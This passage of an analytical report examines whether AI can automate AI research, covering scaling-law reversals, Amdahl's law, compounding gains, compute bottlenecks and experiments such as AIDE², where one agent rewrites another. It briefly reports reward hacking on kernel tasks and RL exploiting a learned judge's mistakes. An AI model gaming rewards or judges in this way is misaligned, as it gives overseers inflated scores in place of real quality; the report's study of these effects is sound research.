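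The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching one loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one, which takes more compute. They extrapolated this trend to the compute of a 2023 model:

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
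| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. By this estimate, 88% of the gain came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale, the Transformer and the better balance. A small test could still have detected part of that gain. The Transformer was already ahead in the small experiments, so a program could have recognized it as an improvement, though a smaller one. The better balance would have gone unrecognized because the old and new rules perform about equally well at small scale.

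The estimate also depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, about 100,000 times fewer than the largest models in the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, and their analysis stops in 2023, before RL became a major source of progress.

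Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did test the effect of data. They trained small models using different combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared benchmark scores. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress.

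This result suggests that verifiable subtasks cover more than Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's comment that automated researchers could find many data improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. But Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They also warn that the main benefit of many model changes was to make large training runs stable and practical, which small tests don't reward.

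The two studies are compatible because Patel and Han's comparison leaves out both of the changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, and they found the best balance between model size and amount of training text for every combination. Both studies measure how much known improvements helped, not how people came up with them, so neither shows what share of progress automatic scoring could have produced.

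### When the better recipe loses the small test

Suppose two training recipes have the losses

$$L_A = 2 + C^{-0.10}, \qquad L_B = 2 + 1.2\,C^{-0.15}$$

where $C$ is the compute, measured in units of one small experiment. Recipe B starts out worse but improves faster:

| Compute | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.200 | A |
| 10 | 2.794 | 2.850 | A |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.601 | B |
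| 10,000 | 2.398 | 2.301 | B |

In the small experiment, B needs more than three times as much compute as A to reach the same loss. At 10,000 units, A needs about 16 times as much compute as B. A search that tests every idea at one unit will reject B, and RL on the same score will teach a model to stop proposing ideas like B. Repeating the runs doesn't help, because A really is better at that size.

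Researchers partly deal with this problem by fitting *scaling laws*, curves that predict the loss at larger scales from several small runs. Here, runs at 1 and 10 units would be enough if the researchers knew that both recipes' losses level off at 2. After subtracting 2, each recipe's loss follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and the lines cross at about 38 units. Testing each recipe this way takes 11 units of compute, compared with 1 for the smallest run alone and 10,000 for the largest.

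In practice, nobody knows the lowest possible loss in advance, so the fit needs more runs. The fit is also sensitive to small errors. If the measured loss for B at 10 units were 0.01 too high, the predicted crossing would move from 38 to 58 units. The best settings may change with scale, so a recipe can appear to scale badly if it isn't tuned properly at each size.

Even careful researchers have made such errors. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more text, and recommended too little text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models, the omission of some of their parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, the better balance listed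 in the table of past progress.

The ranking of some real training datasets may also reverse with scale. Patel and Han found that training on the Pile, a varied text collection, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. They expect the Pile to do better at larger scales because it contains much more text. Their GPT-NeoX recipe beat GPT-2 at smaller budgets but lost to it at the largest, though they think this reversal may be noise.

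Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some methods can't be usefully tested on small models. Epoch AI notes that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

### Amdahl's law for research

By Amdahl's law, making half of research ten times faster would make the whole about 1.8 times as fast. The result changes a lot with the share of work that AI speeds up:

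| Share of work sped up | Overall speedup if that share is 10× as fast | Overall speedup if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 20× |

If AI already does half of the work ten times faster, having it do 80% of the work at that speed helps far more than having it do the same half instantly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law in this way and treats the novel part of a job as the part that people still do. The paper also mentions a counterargument, Gustafson's law, under which people can use extra speed to do more work in the same time, not just to finish a fixed project sooner.

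Kwa analyzed an eightfold increase in the code merged at Anthropic. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and coding took half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only double the amount of research, and so the amount of useful code. The increase is far above that limit. If the extra code is as useful as the old, then researchers must be substituting code for other work, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about which to run.

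Kwa therefore uses a formula in which more code can partly make up for less of everything else. If code and other work are equally important and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times as much research per person, which is above Amdahl's limit of 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI speeds up unimportant code the most.

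Jones (2026) likewise argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the field's bottlenecks are. For verifiable subtasks, the bottleneck is strong if many quick experiments cannot make up for a poor choice of what to study.

### Whether automatic scoring can cover more

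One of several ways to score more kinds of research is to grade the work with a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria. 박정환 describes rubrics as a middle ground between formal checks and a judge's overall impression, and cites work in which rubrics written by models came closer to those written by experts. One criterion for a research paper could be that its measure of success isn't circular, an objection an expert raised to one of the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

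A model still has to apply the rubric, and RL would reward outputs that exploit any mistake it makes. 박정환 cites a study by Gao and colleagues, which found that training hard against a learned judge first raises real quality and then lowers it, even as the judge's score keeps rising. A rubric with specific questions is easier for people to audit, but it doesn't remove this problem.

Predicted results make it practical to score many more ideas, as Lin and colleagues' method did. They don't help with ranking reversals unless the predictor was trained on results from larger models. A company with records of many large runs could train such a predictor, but there are far fewer large runs than small ones.

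Developers can also make tasks from published research by hiding a paper's method and rewarding an agent for achieving the same gain, as one benchmark did with the NanoGPT speedrun's records. These tasks could include methods that only work at scale, because researchers have already run the large experiments, but checking a different solution from the agent would require another large experiment. Replication also teaches an agent little about when to give up on a direction, because papers mostly report what worked.

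The most ambitious possibility is that models learn general skills on verifiable tasks, such as debugging, measuring noise and designing fair comparisons, and then use them on questions without a score. Scored tasks then wouldn't need to cover all of research. Zhou and colleagues' agents improved on real data science contests after training on tiny artificial ones, but the results of testing transfer to open-ended research are much less encouraging.

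Sceptics say that this still leaves out the choice of problem and metric. Two of Owen's interviewees doubted that AI able to pass engineering tests would help much with their work, which they described as more open-ended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that benchmarks leave out ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. The survey that 박정환 summarizes describes frame lock-in, a failure that a system's own metrics can't detect, in which the system keeps improving within a fixed way of seeing the problem.

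AI could also influence which problems researchers choose. In Codreanu and colleagues' study, scientists reported a shift towards safer questions. If researchers prefer questions that AI can help answer quickly, verifiable subtasks could make up a growing share of their work without covering more of what makes research valuable.

One reply is that AI already helps choose problems. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. This is evidence that scientists find the suggestions useful, but it doesn't show that the suggestions lead to better research than the scientists' own ideas.

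Another reply is that choosing a problem takes little time, so leaving it to people would barely slow research down. Owen's interviews support the claim that choosing is quick, but a count of hours doesn't capture how a poor choice can waste all the work that follows. Somebody had to doubt an accepted rule for training large models before Hoffmann and colleagues could use hundreds of measured losses to show that it was wrong.

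## Whether the gains compound or run out

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This saving would matter much more if it helped Google build a better AlphaEvolve, which then found further savings.

### Three routes from one gain to the next

An efficiency gain can let a team run more experiments with the same compute, and there is good evidence for this. Karpathy's agent made nanochat train 11% faster, and Qu and colleagues evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour after speeding up their test system. There is less evidence that more experiments lead to proportionally more discoveries. Qu and colleagues' search made most of its progress in the first 15% of the run, and a leading NanoGPT contestant told METR that ideas were scarcer than compute.

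A company can instead use the gain to train a stronger model with the same compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect using Epoch AI's capabilities index. In past models, a 1% increase in training compute was associated with a rise of about 0.065 points, and they assume that a 1% gain in efficiency has the same effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Google would need about 15 savings of 1% to improve a model by that much.

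Training on verifiable subtasks could also make the model itself a better researcher. Zhou and colleagues' agents improved on real data science contests after training on artificial ones, and Lin and colleagues' model proposed good training recipes for a model family it had not seen. But neither team used its trained model to develop the next one, so these results cover only one round. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled could reflect all three routes, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

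### When the total stays finite

Suppose the first round produces a gain $g$, and this gain causes a further gain of $q$ times its size in the next round, and so on. If $q$ is below 1, the total is

$$g + qg + q^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-q}$$

A first gain of 1% would grow to about 2% if $q$ were 0.5, and to about 10% if $q$ were 0.9. The table gives the total as a multiple of the first gain:

| $q$ | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
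|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

When $q$ is 1, every round raises efficiency by the same percentage, and gains of 1% per round double it in about 70 rounds. When $q$ is above 1, the percentage gain grows with each round.

Only gains caused by the previous gain count towards $q$. Karpathy's agent cut nanochat's training time by 11% in one round and by 8% in the next. The second round drew on ideas from another project, so the agent would probably have found most of the 8% cut without the first round. The two cuts therefore don't show that $q$ is about 0.75.

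The formula also leaves out how long each round takes. Even with a $q$ above 1, progress would be slow at first if each round took months, as AlphaEvolve's rounds do.

### A rough estimate of q

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback loop into three steps, and multiplying their strengths gives $q$:

$$q = r \times e \times c$$

- $r$ is the percentage by which efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%. They put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
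- $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index.
- $c$ is the number of points gained per unit of growth in efficiency, measured on a natural logarithmic scale. They put it at about 6.5.

With these values, $q$ reaches 1 if one more index point makes research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about $e$, so they estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a $q$ of about 0.6. Any initial gain would then grow to a little over twice its size.

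The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's work, which is only one input to research. Both problems mean the true $q$ is lower than estimated. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing.

The result also depends on how fast efficiency has been improving. If it grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2026, and research effort still only tripled, the same calculation would give a $q$ of about 1.2. If efficiency grew 1.6-fold a year, a low estimate, $q$ would be about 0.25. Research effort may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. The available data therefore don't establish whether $q$ is above or below 1.

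In a METR note on the paper (2026), two of its authors say that an acceleration could fizzle out for several reasons. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much headroom is left

Even if $q$ starts above 1, it can't stay there when the quantity being improved approaches a limit. For a kernel, that limit is the speed-of-light bound. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast.

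One way to judge the value of a twofold efficiency gain is to calculate how long ordinary progress would take to achieve it. If efficiency grows by a factor of $a$ each year, doubling it takes $12 \ln 2 / \ln a$ months.

| What the estimate covers | Growth per year | Time to gain a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 7.6 months |
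| All of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| All of training, newer estimate | 10× | 3.6 months |
| Catching up with an existing capability | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months |

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest figure, which excludes gains from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to match a given capability, and matching an existing model may be easier than advancing the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between these extremes, with halving times of 6 to 8 months.

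At threefold growth per year, doubling the speed of all training would be equivalent to less than eight months of ordinary progress. The kernel that AlphaEvolve improved took up about 5% of Gemini's training time, so doubling the speed of only that kernel would save about 2.6% of training time, equivalent to about nine days of progress at that rate.

The remaining headroom varies a lot between tasks:

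| Task | Limit | Evidence about the remaining headroom |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Speed-of-light bound | The leading system's benchmark kernels take 2.5 to 4 times as long as the bound |
| Hardware utilization | 100% of peak arithmetic speed | A run at 40% could become at most 2.5 times as fast |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Best settings for a given recipe | Good tuning methods reached similar losses within a day |
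| NanoGPT speedrun | None known | Training time has fallen by a factor of about 400 |

Hardware utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run uses. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* reports that it varied by less than a factor of 2 across large training runs over six years. The comment disputes an estimate that system optimizations had made training up to 20 times as efficient, and says that much of this work only offset the growing communication overhead of using more chips. Gundlach similarly found that software improvements that don't reduce the amount of arithmetic looked relatively minor. So faster kernels may be necessary just to keep large clusters efficient, without raising the overall pace.

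The gains from tuning a fixed training script run out quickly, but each new architecture or optimizer needs new settings, so tuning gives another small gain after every larger discovery.

The speedrun is the best evidence that there is plenty of room for improvement. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. But agents may not be able to make the improvements that remain. The best agent in METR's speedrun test gained only 1.5%.

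*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples on a tree. More of the same robots would clear the low branches sooner but wouldn't reach the high ones. A better robot can reach higher, so each new generation of models would bring a jump in progress that soon levels off. For these jumps to compound, the apples each robot picks would have to help build another that reaches much higher.

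### Whether new discoveries can reopen the headroom

New chips and number formats can make room for faster kernels. If agents could do in days what took experts two years with FlashAttention on Hopper GPUs, they would achieve a large gain much sooner. But the new kernels would only use speed the chip already had, and the agents would then have to wait for the next chip. The gains from smaller number formats are also limited. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data moved by a factor of 4, and going from 4 bits to 1 could gain at most another factor of 4, probably with some loss of quality.

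New algorithms can bring further gains, because the speed-of-light bound applies only to a given computation. Sparse attention, for example, has a shorter minimum runtime than ordinary attention. Brunborg's table of repeated phrases made the speedrun six times as fast, mainly by reducing the training the model needed. This is a good reply to the headroom argument, but agents have been much worse at finding new algorithms than at writing kernels. None of Prime Intellect's 153 optimizer runs produced a fundamentally new method.

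Another reply is that small gains multiply. Speedrun contestants more than halved the record time in a year, mostly through improvements of 1% or 2% that each shortened the whole training run. But when improvements affect only one part of a process, the other parts limit the total gain. This is Amdahl's law, which Cunningham and colleagues illustrate with two necessary processes whose costs add up.

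Suppose each of the two processes takes half of the time and AI repeatedly doubles the speed of one of them. The first doubling saves 25% of the original time, the second 12.5% and the third 6.25%. Each saving is half the previous one, as in the series with $q = 0.5$, so the total never exceeds 50%.

The last reply is that algorithms have no known limit nearby. Nobody has worked out the minimum compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 shrinks to less than 100-fold at small compute scales, even after allowing for innovations they hadn't tested.

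If progress continues to depend on scale, better algorithms may bring little benefit without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With $T$ fixed at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Real progress is unlikely to stop this abruptly. Past algorithms may also have depended on scale partly because researchers were looking for methods that suited ever larger models. If compute stopped growing, researchers and AI systems would have more reason to look for other kinds of improvement.

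### Whether efficiency gains pay for more experiments

Researchers also disagree about whether a fixed supply of compute would stop the feedback loop by limiting experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automates AI research, feedback could outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and having more or smarter researchers doesn't increase the supply.

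Economists often represent this with the formula

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is research labour, and $\rho$ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If $\rho$ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can speed up progress by at most a factor of $2^{-1/\rho}$. Epoch AI used an estimate from US manufacturing, about −0.4, which gives a maximum of roughly 6. A value of −0.2 gives 32.

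Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that research needs experiments, not a fixed amount of compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same GPUs can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Efficiency gains would then increase both inputs to research, and the formula's maximum would no longer apply.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider the case where only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful. In that case, efficiency gains don't increase the number of these experiments, because companies also use the gains to improve their largest models.

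Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for experiments and its largest model takes 50 units to train, so it can run two full-size experiments. If efficiency doubles, training the same model takes 25 units, and the company can run four. But if it uses the gain to train a better model with the same 50 units, a full-size experiment still takes 50 and it can still run only two. The company can't use the same gain for both a stronger model and more full-size experiments, though it can run twice as many small experiments either way.

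Whitfill and Wu tested both versions with data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. In the version based on total compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour can replace compute fairly easily. In the version based on near-frontier experiments, it was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean labour can't replace such experiments at all.

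Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and crude data on research compute. They assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio could bias the results if the true ratio changed over time, especially in the version based on near-frontier experiments, but not if it stayed constant.

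Forethought also points out that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because total compute rose enormously over the same period.

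The dispute depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. Whitfill and Wu note that if experiments at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. But that is a one-time increase unless researchers keep getting better at extrapolating. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes testing such questions directly, for example by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams.

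### An agent that rewrote another agent

Weco AI, a company that develops research agents, has tested whether an improved agent is better at making further improvements. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites another agent's code. The code controls how the second agent searches for solutions, what it remembers and what it puts into its prompts. The weights of the underlying language models don't change.

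1. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions and rewrites the best one.
2. The new version works on machine learning, algorithm and agent design tasks, with a fixed budget for each.
3. A program scores its solutions on data that the new version can't see.
4. If the average score beats the previous best, the new version becomes the one to rewrite next.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

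The final version also did well on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contest rating) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, from 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

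The lead over the human-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench but within the margin of error on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The rate of reward hacking on a separate set of kernel tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although the system had not selected for this.

Some of the improvement came from making each attempt cheaper, which let the agent try more solutions for the same money. The starting agent put its full history into every prompt, while the final one used a short summary, so the typical prompt shrank to between a seventh and a fiftieth of its former length. The final agent also switched between several search strategies instead of always refining the best solution so far.

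However, Weco's human-built agent wrote all of these changes. The improved agents were better at the benchmark tasks, but none of them did any of the rewriting during the run. To test whether an improved agent would be better at rewriting, Srikanth and colleagues took the best version from the first 50 steps and had both that version and the human-built agent try to improve it as outer agents. Each outer agent made three runs of 50 steps.

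The improved agent reached an average grade of 0.780, and the human-built one 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but the runs varied too much to establish that this difference was real. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

All three results, including the 0.778 from the original run, are close to 0.78. That may be near the highest grade the agents could reach with this language model and budget. If so, even a much better outer agent could not have raised the final grade much. A harder set of tasks would be a better test.

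Wu and colleagues likewise find in their survey that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings. They find no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### The cost of checking each improvement

A system that improves itself also has to test its changes, and this can take more computation than the work it is supposed to speed up. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this overhead for agents that worked through a series of programming and terminal tasks. The agents updated only their notes, skills or control code, while the language models' weights stayed fixed. The "tax" is the number of tokens the models used to produce and test these updates.

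The simplest method kept one note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model revised the note if any recent task had failed, and it never tested whether the new note was better. The table combines the results for two language models, with 388 task attempts per method:

| Method | What it updates | Average accuracy | Total tokens (billions) | Verification's share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
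| No updates | Nothing | 54.5% | 0.93 | – |
| ReasoningBank | Memories | 53.6% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | Control code | 57.1% | 2.55 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | Skills | 55.4% | 3.04 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | Control code | 55.0% | 2.73 | 93.6% |
| Simple note | One note | 59.2% | 0.95 | 0% |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in token use are not. Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI all used more tokens to improve the agent than to do the tasks. In one case, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest old versions and 182 million to do all 89 tasks. Depending on the method, between 24% and 64% of the tokens used for improvement went to changes that no later task used. The exception was the simple note, where later tasks used every revision.

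An improvement that takes many tokens to produce can still save tokens overall if the agent does enough work afterwards. On one series of 89 tasks, the agents that Meta-Harness produced used 30 million fewer tokens than the agent with the simple note, but the updates had used 578 million. At that rate, the savings would offset the updates after about 1,700 tasks. An AI company could easily give an agent that much work, so Zhang and colleagues' results are more discouraging for short projects than for widely used agents.

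Developers may also be able to test agents less. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes ELITE, a system that reads the code of several modified agents and combines their compatible changes without scoring each agent on tasks. It raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two earlier methods reached 86.7% and 88.3% but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long.

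Detecting a gain half as large against the same noise takes about four times as many runs. If every gain is half the last, each round therefore needs about four times as many runs as the one before and delivers half the improvement, so the number of runs per unit of improvement rises about eightfold each round. Cheaper runs would offset some of the added expense, but a loop with a $q$ of 0.5 could stop being worth running after only a few rounds.
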